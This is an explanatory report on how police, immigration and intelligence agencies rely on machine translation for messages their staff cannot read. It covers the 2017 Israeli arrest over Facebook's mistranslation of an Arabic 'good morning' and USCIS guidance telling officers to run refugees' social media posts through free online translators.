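# Machine translation errors when officials review foreign-language messages they cannot read

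## How foreign-language messages reach officials who cannot read them

Machine translation is translation by software, without a human translator. Police forces, immigration services, intelligence agencies and armies use it on foreign-language messages their staff cannot understand, such as intercepted calls, chat threads from a seized phone, a visa applicant's social media posts and tips sent through a web form. An official reads the output and decides whether to investigate further, refuse an application or make an arrest. In 2017, Israeli police arrested someone over a mistranslated "good morning" post. The source text is the message as its author wrote or spoke it. US agencies use "linguist" to mean a person qualified to read the source text and translate it for them.

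Agencies turn to software mainly because of the volume of material. New Zealand detectives investigating a killing in 2024 had 250 hours of intercepted Mandarin calls, in more than 2,500 files, and little interpreter time. According to police papers described in *Police AI* (Pennington, 2026), OpenAI's speech model Whisper processed the calls in 10 hours, where a person would have needed about 750. Machine translation is also common in more routine work. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher et al., 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom, a third of whom had used machine translation at work. Most of these users worked in health and social care, but some were in legal and police services. Few had any training in it, and many relied on their own devices and free public tools.

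### From collection to action

In an invented example, a guitarist in Rosario, Argentina, sends a bandmate a voice note the night before a concert, saying "Mañana la rompemos en el estadio." The literal translation is "Tomorrow we break it at the stadium," but in Argentine slang "romperla" means to do something brilliantly, so he is predicting a very good show.

An agency first has to collect the note, by intercepting it or by copying it from a phone. In a second New Zealand case, investigators used the phone-cracking tool Cellebrite to extract threads from WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Agencies often collect only fragments, so our note might arrive without the weeks of chat about rehearsals that would have explained it.

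Software then identifies the language, so that the right model handles the message. According to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, the FBI describes a tool of this kind for sorting voice samples. Short messages and mixed languages give such software little evidence. Even a correct label can easily omit the dialect, meaning a regional or social variety that differs from the written standard. The label "Spanish" is correct for the guitarist's note, but it leaves out the one fact that matters, which is that the Spanish is Argentine.

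Speech also needs transcription. The survey *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) describes the usual method as running speech recognition and then treating the result as ordinary text, so recognition errors carry into every later step. Tone and laughter are mostly lost. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can also produce text that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric, as Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. Whisper can also turn foreign speech directly into English text, which leaves no written source text, so anyone who wants to check the English has to go back to the recording.

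Suppose the translation reads "Tomorrow we smash it up at the stadium." The next step is flagging, which means marking a message that may be threatening or disqualifying. The flag might come from a word list, a program trained on earlier cases, or an officer skimming the English.

What officials see on screen when they review a message varies a good deal. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has run a language model on its tip line since May 2025. Its parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), describes the system in an inventory entry, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list. If the tip is in another language, the analyst can click a button to translate its fuller description into English. The analyst therefore first reads such a tip as a summary that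 is also a translation. Carpuat and colleagues call such translation covert and warn that it makes reliability even harder for users to judge.

In the last step, officials act on the message, through a second interview, a refusal, a search or further surveillance. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that Israeli military staff can cross-check transcribed and translated calls and texts with the army's own targeting systems. By then the message is one item in a person's profile. The profile shows when a call took place and who was on it, but staff have to take an extra step to hear the original audio or open the translated transcript.

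Most agencies perform triage at some point, using machine translation to decide which messages a linguist will see. The New Zealand investigators, who called this grading, put 350,000 lines of Chinese material into Google Translate to find out what was worth passing to the translators. Carpuat and colleagues repeat a long-standing classification that groups triage with browsing foreign news, as uses in which readers want the gist and can tolerate imperfect quality. That is reasonable for news, but in an investigation, as Biometric Update points out, triage can determine what gets read at all, and a rough translation may be the only reading a message receives.

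### How the software translates

Phrase-based systems were the standard from the early 2000s until about 2016. They learned from large collections of texts paired with human translations, from which the software built a table of short word sequences, their likely counterparts and a probability for each pair. Given a foreign sentence f, the system cut it into pieces, looked the pieces up, reordered them and searched for the English sentence e with the highest score. In its simplest form the score was

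P(f | e) × P(e)

The first factor measures how well the English accounts for the foreign sentence. The second measures how probable the English is as English, regardless of the foreign sentence. A fluent candidate could therefore be chosen even if it conveyed the meaning poorly. In practice, though, the output was often clumsy, and words missing from the table usually came through untranslated, so readers had some warning that the translation might be wrong.

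Neural systems replaced them. A single network encodes the source sentence as numbers and then produces the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time:

P(e | f) = P(e₁ | f) × P(e₂ | e₁, f) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂, f) × …

A neural network chooses each new word based on the source sentence and the English it has produced so far. Its translations read far better than those of earlier systems. But when the source contains unfamiliar slang or a misspelling, the network may rely mostly on the English it has already produced and continue with something plausible. Because it builds words from fragments, it seldom leaves a visible gap in the translation.

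General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text, and they translate when a user instructs them to. They too produce the output piece by piece, but they can take in much more context than a typical older system, such as the earlier thread or a note that the speaker is from Rosario. Either might be enough to get "romperla" right. They can also condense or leave things out while translating, as the ICE summaries do by design.

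Some systems translate through a third language, usually English. They may translate Arabic into English and then into Hebrew, for example, because they have far more paired text to train on for each of those steps than for Arabic and Hebrew directly. Errors in the first translation carry over into the second. Distinctions that English lacks are also lost. Arabic and Hebrew verbs both show whether the speaker is addressing a man or a woman, but the English "you" does not, so the Hebrew verb may have the wrong gender. Models with no explicit English step have a similar, less direct problem. Because most of their training text is in English or a few other well-supported languages, those languages become "intermediaries" for the rest, as the policy analyst Aliya Bhatia put it in an article carried by TRT World.

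### Terms for what goes wrong

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent error | A wrong translation that reads naturally, so nothing in it signals the mistake | A man in Madrid writes "Estoy constipado" (I have a cold). The output is "I'm constipated." |
| Critical error | A translation error that changes the meaning enough to change a decision | A refugee writes of an armed group, "Nunca les pagué" (I never paid them). The output is "I paid them." |
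| False alarm | A flag on a harmless message | The guitarist's note, translated as "Tomorrow we smash it up at the stadium", draws a flag for planned violence. |
| Missed threat | A threatening message that receives no flag | A man planning an attack writes "Traé el fierro" (slang for "Bring the gun"). The output is "Bring the iron", and nobody flags it. |

"Fluent" and "critical" describe a translation, while "false alarm" and "missed threat" describe what the agency did with the message. An agency can raise a false alarm or miss a threat even when the translation is perfect. For example, it may flag a student's joke about blowing up the school before an exam, whatever language the joke is in.

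Translation errors are dangerous when they are both fluent and critical. "I paid them" is an ordinary English sentence, but if the software had returned "Never them paid I no", the officer would at least have known to ask someone. People do catch visibly bad output. The production director of a Chicago-area translation company told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the company tried machine translation on extracts from law enforcement interviews, found much of the result to be nonsense and did not use it. Readers seem to be less well protected against fluent errors. In the research that Carpuat and colleagues review, clumsy language tends to lower people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning can mislead them more.

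### Translating first or flagging first

An agency can translate every message into English and then filter the translations, or filter the originals and translate only the messages it selects. *A survey of methods to ease the development of highly multilingual text mining applications*, a 2014 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that translating first is the most common approach. In the Centre's experience, however, filtering in the source language is more efficient than filtering machine-translated text. The obstacle is the cost of building filtering software for each new language, whereas an agency that works only in English can reuse one set of English tools for everything.

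The order also changes what a reviewer can notice. When translation comes before flagging, the reviewer sees an English message with a word such as "smash" highlighted. The flag adds no evidence beyond the translation, although the two seem to support each other. The flag was based on the translation, so if "smash" is a mistranslation, the flag is wrong too.

When messages are flagged before they are translated, the flag and the English can come from separate programs and may conflict. A flagging program that could interpret Argentine slang would not flag the guitarist's message. It would flag "Traé el fierro" as a reference to a weapon, and the reviewer would see that flag beside the translation "Bring the iron", a mismatch odd enough to prompt a question. However, messages without a flag stay untranslated, so an English-speaking officer cannot happen to notice something the software missed.

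Some systems search the source text with English queries, which blurs the distinction between the two orders. MATERIAL, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, funded such work. *Beyond Ranked Lists* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry, which retrieved sets of relevant documents in languages including Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. A related demonstration, *Massively Multi-Lingual Event Understanding* (2023), lets a user search in English for a type of event, such as Angela Merkel communicating with someone about Ukraine. It ranks results partly by confidence that it extracted the event correctly and partly by the estimated likelihood that the foreign phrase means the same as the English one. That estimate is itself a judgement about translation, and slang can cause errors in it as it does in translation. For speech, *Cross-language Information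 Retrieval* suggests using such search to triage recordings for expert speakers of the language, because people cannot skim audio quickly and speech translation was less accurate than text translation in 2021.

DHS's entry on the ICE tip line does not specify whether the model chooses a case category from the original tip or from its own English summary. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether a category that matches the summary is independent evidence that the summary is accurate.

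### Who reads the result

A reviewer who can read the original message can check the translation against it or ignore the translation. That reviewer can still misjudge the message. For example, a Spanish speaker from Madrid may not know what "la rompemos" means in Rosario.

A reviewer who sees only the translation has the English, the flag and whatever else is in the file, and there are formal limits to what anyone can infer from these. Gabe Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US think tank, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that a person who speaks only one language is very likely to miss errors. Official descriptions tend not to address this problem. DHS's entry for a social media tool at US Customs and Border Protection, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, lists translation among the tool's functions and stresses that an officer reviews all results. The only error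 it names is a mislabelled object. It does not state whether the reviewing officer can read the language of the post, and if the officer cannot, the review does not cover the translation.

The third kind of reviewer sees the translation and can call a linguist. The FBI employs linguists and also uses AI for language translation, which MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* lists among the bureau's high-impact AI systems. Its director, Kash Patel, has claimed that current models translate with 80% accuracy, which frees the linguists for the 20% that needs a human. The Washington Examiner reported the figure in *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) but did not explain how the bureau measured it or whether it counts words, sentences or whole messages. Even if the figure is right, someone has to know which 20% is wrong before a linguist can be asked to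 check it, and a fluent error gives the reviewer no reason to ask.

Compulsory checks solve part of this problem. In the New Zealand killing case, qualified translators had to validate all evidence after Whisper had helped detectives decide what to focus on. This should catch a harmless call that the software made sound sinister, but it is much less likely to catch a sinister call that the software made sound dull, because nobody would submit that call as evidence. Compulsory checks also help only if they are done. The Israeli military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one of its intelligence officers told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew.

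In any of these systems, the flagging software cannot detect a translation error if it works from the English. A linguist could, given the original message and a reason to open it. The guitarist would recognize the error at once, but he is unlikely to see the English before an official has acted on it, and an appeal helps him only if somebody then shows him the sentence. If the error causes officials to miss a threat, the one person who knows what the message meant has every reason to keep quiet.

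## The 2017 arrest over a mistranslated "good morning" post

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank over a Facebook post, and he got the chance to tell officials what it meant only after the arrest. The main account is Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017), which most other outlets drew on.

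### From the photo to the release

The man worked on a building site in Beitar Illit, a largely ultra-Orthodox Israeli settlement near Jerusalem. According to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), on 15 October he posted a photo of himself on Facebook, smiling beside a bulldozer with a cup of coffee and a cigarette. His caption was one Arabic word, يصبحهم, a colloquial good-morning wish. Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

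Members of the public seem to have flagged the post. Israel National News reported that locals had complained about threats they had seen on social media. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* relays a Jerusalem Post report that police received multiple complaints from civilians. If the people complaining had read the caption in Hebrew or English, they were all repeating the same machine translation. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* notes that the Israeli military also monitors Palestinians' social media, but does not claim that this monitoring found the post.

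Officers read the translation together with the photo and suspected that the man meant to drive the bulldozer at people. They arrested him later the same day, according to Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest*. The stated ground was suspicion of incitement. Before the mistake came out, Israel National News reported that police were investigating whether he was planning an attack or encouraging others to carry one out.

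Police questioned him for several hours, realized their mistake and let him go. The Jewish Press (2017) reports that he kept insisting he had written "good morning" until police asked someone who could read Arabic to look at the post. Haaretz's English report does not include this detail. If this account is right, police needed only one person to read one word to clear him, and they were able to find that person within hours. He later deleted the post and declined to speak to reporters.

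### What police confirmed

Police told some outlets much less than others. Their spokeswoman Luba Samri told the news agency AFP that officers had detained a Palestinian for questioning over suspected incitement on his Facebook page, and had "immediately released" him when the suspicion proved false. Police would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's version, according to the AFP story, which Arab News ran as *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). A spokeswoman for the West Bank district told Magid of The Times of Israel much the same, confirming the arrest, the reason for it and the release.

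According to Haaretz, the district police told its reporter more. They confirmed "the details", blamed the arrest on a translation mistake and agreed that the caption meant "good morning".

The arrest and release are well established. The evidence that a translation caused the arrest is slightly weaker, because it depends on what the district police told Haaretz. But nothing police told the other outlets contradicts that account, and Facebook separately admitted that the translation was wrong.

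The claim with the least support is that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. It comes only from Haaretz, and Magid credits Haaretz for it. It is unclear whether police confirmed this detail. The Jewish Press's story about the Arabic reader fits the claim well, but it also relied on Haaretz's reporting, so it is not clearly an independent source.

### Facebook's apology and its new translation system

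Facebook apologized to the man and his family. Necip Fazil Ayan, an engineering manager in its language technologies group, told Gizmodo that Facebook's systems had "misinterpreted what this individual posted" and that the company had taken steps to address the issue. He did not explain what the steps were or what had caused the error. Specialists also asked about the error in two Twitter threads. Facebook had not answered either thread when readers discussed them in the comments on the linguistics blog Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017).

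The arrest came about ten weeks after Facebook had finished changing its translation technology. On 3 August 2017 the company announced that neural networks now produced all its translations (Meyer, 2017, *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*). Facebook's own account, *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*, reported an average relative gain of 11 percent over its phrase-based systems in BLEU, a common automatic score for translation accuracy. Because that figure is an average over all languages, it can rise while translations of a particular dialect remain poor. In August, Ayan had described Facebook's problem as different from most because its users write so much slang and informal language, a remark that Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017) quoted after the arrest.

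The caption was one word, so the new networks' ability to use the whole sentence didn't help. The photo might have helped, but Facebook described photos as something its software might use in the future, so the software probably translated the word without the photo.

The system's handling of unknown words may also have mattered. When the network had no direct translation for a word, it put in a placeholder. The software then looked up the original word in a bilingual lexicon that Facebook had built from its training data, and replaced the placeholder with the result. In Facebook's example, "tmrw" became "mañana" in Spanish. This helps with misspellings and abbreviations, but it also means that a word the network could not handle might still come out as ordinary English. Nobody outside Facebook knows whether the caption went through the lexicon, or whether the old phrase-based system would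 have done any better.

Ayan told Gizmodo that mistakes like these "might happen from time to time". One arrest is not enough to work out how often. Facebook was producing 4.5 billion translations a day. If, hypothetically, one in a billion turned a harmless post into a threat, there would be more than 1,600 such errors a year. Nobody has published the real rate, or a count of how many wrong translations police read.

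Counting the known cases would reveal little about how common these errors are. This case became public because the man was in custody and could dispute the translation, any Arabic speaker could check the word, and a newspaper heard about it. Someone whom police only watch because of a similar error may never find out, and an error that makes a real threat look harmless leads to no arrest for a newspaper to report.

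### How "good morning" could become "hurt them"

The caption is short for الله يصبحهم بالخير, which one commenter on Language Log translated literally as "may God make them spend the morning well". The man wrote only the verb and its ending, leaving readers to infer "God" and "well". Another commenter suspected that the expression is more common in speech than in formal Arabic, and so might not have appeared in the software's training texts. The greeting that beginners learn, صباح الخير, has the same three root consonants as the verb but looks different.

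Facebook's software correctly translated the ending هم as "them" and got only the verb wrong. The correct part made the translation look worse, because in a settlement an Israeli reader would naturally take "them" to mean the residents. The Arabic verb is in the third person, with God as the unstated subject, whereas "hurt them" in English looks like an order.

Journalists, linguists and blog commenters have made three main suggestions for where the wrong verb came from. None of them had access to Facebook's system. Arabic leaves most short vowels unwritten, so the table gives only the written letters. ḥ and h are different letters.

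| Arabic | Letters | Meaning | Difference from the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| يصبحهم | y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | May He give them a good morning | This is the caption |
| يذبحهم | y-dh-b-ḥ-h-m | He will slaughter them | dh instead of ṣ |
| يصبهم | y-ṣ-b-h-m | Hurt or afflict them | ḥ is missing |
| يصبحهم | y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m | He attacks them in the morning | None; a rare sense of the same verb |

The Jewish Press favoured "slaughter them", and connected it with a notorious Arabic call to slaughter the Jews. A one-letter slip is plausible, since a commenter on Language Log reported that translation engines of the time often replaced, dropped or added a letter when processing typos, rare inflections or dialect words. But Facebook's output used the milder word "hurt", which is hard to explain if the software had read the verb as "slaughter".

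One commenter tried to defend this explanation using the Hebrew translation. Its verb, *lifgoa*, means to strike or harm and is related to *pigua*, the usual word for a terrorist attack. The commenter suggested that the software might have linked the Arabic verb for slaughter with *pigua* and then turned the noun into a verb. That might account for the Hebrew translation, but it doesn't explain "hurt" in the English one.

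The suggestion that the software confused the caption with يصبهم fits better. This also requires a slip of only one letter, and the word can mean "hurt", for instance in medical contexts. "Hurt them" would then be a correct translation of the wrong word, and *lifgoa* is a reasonable Hebrew equivalent. Magid may have had the same word in mind when he wrote that a single letter separates the greeting from "hurt them", though he did not give the Arabic. The explanation is still unproven, and although the commenters could have tested it by entering both words into Facebook's translator that week and comparing the results, none reported doing so.

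The explanation that the software chose a rare sense of the verb does not require a spelling mistake. A commenter found "to attack by morning" in an online Arabic dictionary as one meaning of the verb in the caption. He had never come across that meaning and thought it very strange that software would choose it. He compared it to translating "Can you draw them?" as a question about disembowelling people. Facebook's software learned from translated texts, so the rare sense would have had to outweigh the greeting in those texts. That could happen if the texts were mostly formal, but there is no evidence that it did.

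This explanation also relies heavily on the word "attack", which may not deserve much weight. Haaretz translated Facebook's Hebrew into English as "attack them", but The Jewish Press translated the same Hebrew as "hurt them", and *lifgoa* can mean either. The two translations may therefore both have meant "hurt".

Another commenter supposed that Facebook translated Arabic into Hebrew by way of English. If so, the software produced "hurt them" first and then translated that into Hebrew, and the link between *lifgoa* and *pigua* would be irrelevant. Facebook wrote that it had a separate model for each of its more than 2,000 translation directions. Arabic to Hebrew may have been one of them, but Facebook did not list the directions.

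Another explanation, that the error came from transliteration (spelling a word in another alphabet), seems to be a misunderstanding. Haaretz cited Arabic speakers who said that an "English transliteration" used by Facebook was not a real Arabic word but resembled the verb "to hurt". The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestinian arrested after posting 'Good morning' on Facebook* (2017) turned this into a claim that Facebook converted individual letters instead of translating words. Language Log questioned why a transliteration would be involved at all, and nothing in Facebook's description of its system supports the claim about converting letters.

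Google Translate also got the caption wrong, giving "become them", according to Quartz and one of the commenters. This was probably because the same letters usually spell the verb "becomes" in formal Arabic. But "become them" makes so little sense as a caption that a police officer might have questioned it, whereas Facebook's version was a critical error that read fluently.

### Why the bulldozer seemed to confirm the translation

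The officers had a reason to worry about bulldozers, because attackers had used heavy vehicles against Israelis before. Israel National News described two attacks within a month in which tractor drivers from East Jerusalem rampaged through the city's streets, killing three people in the first and wounding 18 in the second. To someone who remembered such attacks, a man beside a bulldozer with the words "hurt them" appeared to intend to use it as a weapon.

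Unlike the complaints, the photo was independent of Facebook's translation, but it was still poor evidence of a threat. A construction worker's photo of himself at work is likely to include machinery whether he is greeting friends or making a threat, and the coffee and smile fit a greeting better. The earlier attacks were a reason to take a real threat seriously, but they were not evidence that Facebook's software could translate colloquial Arabic accurately. How much to trust such a translation also depends on how rare real threats are among similar posts.

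Once police suspected the man, other things on his page could also look incriminating. Israel National News listed emblems of groups including Fatah, the party that leads the Palestinian Authority, a post in memory of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and posts it described as glorifying stone-throwers. Police might have taken an interest in some of this anyway, but none of it could have helped them translate يصبحهم.

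The same early article reported that the man had posted "Hurt them" and didn't mention a translation, so its readers had no way of knowing that software had written those words. On Facebook, the translation at least came with a link inviting readers to rate it, although anyone who needed the translation couldn't judge its accuracy.

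## Agency records on translation tools in refugee and visa vetting

In 2019 the investigative news outlet ProPublica reported on an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications for refugee status, permanent residence and citizenship. In the manual, USCIS advised officers checking refugees' social media to put posts they could not read into a free online translator.

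The International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid group, had obtained the manual through a public records request. The group was suing the government over refugee family admissions at the time, so it had an interest in publicity, but the wording is the agency's.

### What the manual told officers

The manual calls free services from "Google, Yahoo, Bing, and other search engines" the "most efficient approach" to translating foreign-language content. According to Splinter's *Federal Immigration Office Using Google Translate To Investigate Immigrants' Social Media Posts*, this advice appears in Appendix C, under the heading "Internet Translation Services", and is followed by step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. Between the two, the agency redacted some words that lead into the phrase "if needed". The redacted words may refer to human translators or to something else.

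In its manual, the agency acknowledges that an online service may "occasionally" be inadequate for "foreign text written in a dialect or colloquial usage", and it leaves individual officers to decide whether to request an expert translation.

"Occasionally" is an odd word to use about social media, where colloquial writing is normal. More seriously, officers have to recognize dialect in a language they cannot read. An officer who cannot read Arabic cannot tell a post in formal Arabic from one in the dialect of Aleppo, and a fluent translation may hide the difference. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, told ProPublica that an officer who is not fluent in the language is unlikely to know which posts need another look. Compulsory checks, as in the New Zealand killing case, would avoid this problem for posts that officers plan to use against an applicant,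 but not for threats that the software mistranslated as harmless.

The manual is undated, but it probably dates from 23 October 2017 or later, because the records request covered documents created on or after that date. Much of it is blacked out, and it covers only "follow-to-join" cases, in which someone applies to join a spouse or parent who already has refugee status. The United States admitted 1,679 such people in 2017, about 3% of all the refugees it admitted. That figure excludes anyone the agency screened and refused.

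USCIS did not tell ProPublica whether officers used the same procedures for other refugees, when the manual took effect or whether it was still in use. The agency carried out 11,740 social media screenings in the 2018 fiscal year, but it is unclear how many involved a foreign language. ProPublica did not identify anyone USCIS had refused because of a mistranslated post. The manual is good evidence of what the agency advised, but not of how often that advice led to a wrong decision.

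### ProPublica's test with tweets

ProPublica asked language professors to paste casually written tweets into Google Translate and compare the output with their own reading. In one Urdu tweet, according to Mustafa Menai of the University of Pennsylvania, the writer recalled being spanked a lot and getting a lot of love from their parents. Google Translate rendered this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy."

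An officer would probably notice the error, because calling love "windy" makes no sense. The discretion the manual gives officers might work for this kind of error. But an officer looking for signs of violence would see the word "beating" without knowing who had beaten whom.

The other published example was a Persian joke about senior Iranian officials whose relatives live in the West. A picture showed members of the Iranian elite raising their hands, with the caption "Whose child lives in America?" Google translated the caption as "When will you taste America?" and Microsoft as "Who is the American?" Both translations are grammatical, but Google's could pass for a threat and Microsoft's for an attempt to identify somebody. An officer who tried both services would have seen that the translations differed. The raised hands might also have been a clue, since they fit only the original question.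 But even with a perfect translation, an officer would have to recognize the men to get the joke.

Two tweets are too few to estimate an error rate, and ProPublica didn't report how many tweets the professors tried or whether Google translated any of them well. The test does show that services recommended in the manual could fail on ordinary posts, in one case by producing a fluent but wrong translation. It is weak evidence about the software available in 2026.

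### The agency's assurances

When asked about machine translation, USCIS spokeswoman Jessica Collins told ProPublica that reviewing public social media was "a common sense measure to strengthen our vetting procedures". This answer gives a reason to look at posts but does not address how officers should read them. The agency had also said that information from social media, "by itself, will not be a basis to deny refugee resettlement".

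A second USCIS spokesperson, Dan Hetlage, said the agency "understands the limitations of online translation tools" and uses human translators "as needed", according to The Register's *US immigration uses Google Translate to scan people's social media*. Doug Rand, a former Obama White House official who co-founded an immigration services company, told The Register that USCIS was calling the work vital to national security while investing nothing in the right tools and expertise. USCIS has evidently spent something on human translators, but Hetlage did not say how often officers use them.

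"As needed" has the same weakness as the manual, because the officer has to notice the need. The promise about refusals is more substantial, but it only protects applicants from false alarms and doesn't help officers catch threats they would otherwise miss, which was supposed to be the purpose of the checks.

### What USCIS learned from its pilots

USCIS had evidence about automatic translation from its own trials. After the San Bernardino terrorist attack in December 2015, members of Congress pressed DHS, the parent department of USCIS, to check applicants' social media more widely. In April 2016, Francis Taylor, the department's intelligence chief, and León Rodríguez, the director of USCIS, informed the Secretary of Homeland Security that USCIS was expanding its checks on refugees (Taylor and Rodríguez, 2016, *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion*).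 Staff were to review accounts manually, with some help from software, and were already checking some Syrian refugees this way.

ProPublica quotes two internal reviews of the pilots. An undated draft concludes that "automatic foreign language translation was not sufficient". The other, from June 2016, concerns two cases in which staff had found potentially "derogatory" information, the agency's term for anything that might count against an applicant. Fully vetting those cases required "native Arabic language and subject matter expertise in regional culture, religion, and terrorism".

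The second finding covers only two cases, and ProPublica does not report whether the Arabic expertise cleared the applicants or confirmed the suspicion. The need for cultural and religious knowledge also suggests that a good translation alone would not have been enough. Still, USCIS had reached its conclusion more than a year before the earliest likely date of the manual.

The manual does not necessarily contradict the reviews, because a tool that is insufficient for a final judgement can still be useful for triage if a linguist reads whatever matters. But the reviewers had found that some cases needed an Arabic speaker, and under the manual, officers who did not know Arabic had to work out which ones.

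The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some 'Extreme Vetting' of Muslims Before Trump* made both reviews public in January 2018. Official releases have revealed less. In April 2020, USCIS (2020) sent the American Civil Liberties Union 148 pages of records, only eight of them complete. The records include a review, dated 2 June 2016, of a screening tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is probably the review that ProPublica quotes. USCIS blacked out almost everything after the opening lines, citing exemptions for internal deliberations and law enforcement techniques. The remaining text does not show that language had been a problem.

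The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, also examined the pilots in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017) and concluded that they lacked criteria for success. USCIS had rejected the DARPA tool because the accounts it found did not always belong to the applicants, and officers had to check the matches by hand. But the agency had never set a minimum level of accuracy. The inspectors could not assess specific policies for the pilots because nobody had written any.

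Their published findings do not mention translation, but the lack of a standard, which they criticized, makes "not sufficient" hard to interpret. The phrase could mean that the software garbled half of the posts or that it failed on a few important ones. The department accepted the recommendation and promised to measure how well its tools perform. DHS OIG called the plan "partially responsive" and kept the recommendation open until the department could document clear objectives and standards.

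An undated tally released with the Taylor and Rodríguez memo suggests how rarely the checks found anything. It covers a screening exercise that the legible text does not name. Staff recorded derogatory information in 17 cases, possible derogatory information in 8 and none in 2,474. With so few findings, even rare translation errors could matter. If, hypothetically, mistranslation made one in 200 of the clean cases look suspicious, it would produce about 12 false findings, compared with the 17 recorded. The tally doesn't show how many cases involved translated posts or whether anyone checked the 17 against the originals.

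### How a translated post can lead to a refusal

The same court file contains draft USCIS guidance from October 2017 for officers who interview people applying for immigration benefits. Under the draft, an officer in the agency's fraud and security directorate searches social media and reports anything derogatory, with screenshots and an explanation of why it matters. A second officer uses this report to question the applicant and decide the case. The second officer may therefore depend on both the software's translation and the first officer's understanding of the post.

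The draft warns that dialect, slang, jargon and sarcasm can make it hard to understand a post in context. Its legible parts give no rule on who should translate a post or when to call a linguist. The examples of derogatory information include "commentary that references violence or armed activity" and a user name that refers to violence. One mistranslated word could put a harmless post or user name into one of these categories.

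Two safeguards in the draft are stronger than any reported from the manual. First, social media results should generally not be the only basis for a decision. Second, officers who intend to use such information as evidence must present it to the applicant, in an interview or a written notice, and consider the response. This gives the applicant, who knows what the post meant, a chance to correct the translation before the decision. Officers may also take into account credible testimony that a post was a joke.

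Whether that works depends on how the officer presents the post. Suppose the guitarist from Rosario now lives in the United States and has applied for permanent residence. Years ago he publicly posted "Mañana la rompemos en el estadio", and the report contains the translation "Tomorrow we smash up the stadium." If the interviewing officer shows him the screenshot, he can easily explain the slang. But under the draft, officers may also describe a post without showing it. If the officer asked whether he had ever written about smashing up a stadium, he would truthfully say no, and his answer would look like a lie in the file.

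The draft lets an officer refuse an applicant who cannot explain a material inconsistency and whom the officer no longer believes. The formal reason would then be the applicant's credibility or his failure to meet the burden of proof. USCIS could accurately claim that it had not refused him because of social media alone, even though the problem began with one mistranslated verb.

Guidance from September 2018 on Syrian refugees is more restrictive about what applicants may see. Officers must confront applicants with derogatory posts and let them respond, but must never show them the social media section of the security report, which contains any screenshots, or disclose how USCIS got the information. A Syrian applicant would presumably hear the officer's English description through an interpreter, so the post would have gone from Arabic into English and back into Arabic without the applicant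 seeing the original words. Translating a translation back can expose errors, but only if somebody compares the result with the original. Headquarters also had to review every such case, although the legible text does not show whether its reviewers could read Arabic.

According to a privacy form from April 2018, applicants will get a chance to explain adverse information if they were "unaware" of it. People usually know about their own posts but not about the English version in the file, which the form does not address.

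Checking a translation later may also be difficult. The department listed what officers should record during a pilot in late 2015, which tested a commercial search tool on people who had entered on fiancé visas. The list includes the websites, the search terms, the time spent and a screenshot, but not the language of the post, the translation software or the English output. An officer could record everything on the list and still leave no way to tell where the English wording came from. Online translators change, so the same website might translate the same post differently a year later.

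These papers are incomplete evidence of what agencies do in practice. The 2017 text is a draft marked "pre-decisional", and it is unclear whether USCIS adopted it. Its safeguards also may not bind other agencies. The Register cites the case of Ismail Ajjawi, a Harvard student from Lebanon whom US Customs and Border Protection turned away in 2019 over anti-American posts that his friends had apparently written. The agency reversed its decision after ten days of public pressure. The case suggests that posts could strongly influence border decisions even when the traveller had not written them, though it did not involve translation.

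Refugees who suspect a translation error have little information to support a challenge. Refused refugees can ask for a review, but advocates told ProPublica that they typically get few details of the reasons. The one court ruling ProPublica mentions comes from a police case in Kansas, where a federal judge threw out evidence from a car search because the driver had not fully understood a trooper's request for consent, made in Spanish using Google Translate. A refugee would instead need to find out that a translation was involved and then prove what an officer had misunderstood.

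### Wider checks, and what remains undisclosed in 2026

USCIS had newer guidance on social media in refugee cases by 31 January 2020. Little is legible in the copy it released that spring beyond a sentence about the guidance's purpose and a list of contacts, so any instructions on translation are hidden. USCIS's archived page *Refugee Processing and Security Screening* explains that, for certain refugees, staff combine social media checks with other research into an assessment for the interviewing officer. Like the ICE tip summaries, such an assessment could leave the officer reading an English account of a post instead of the post itself.

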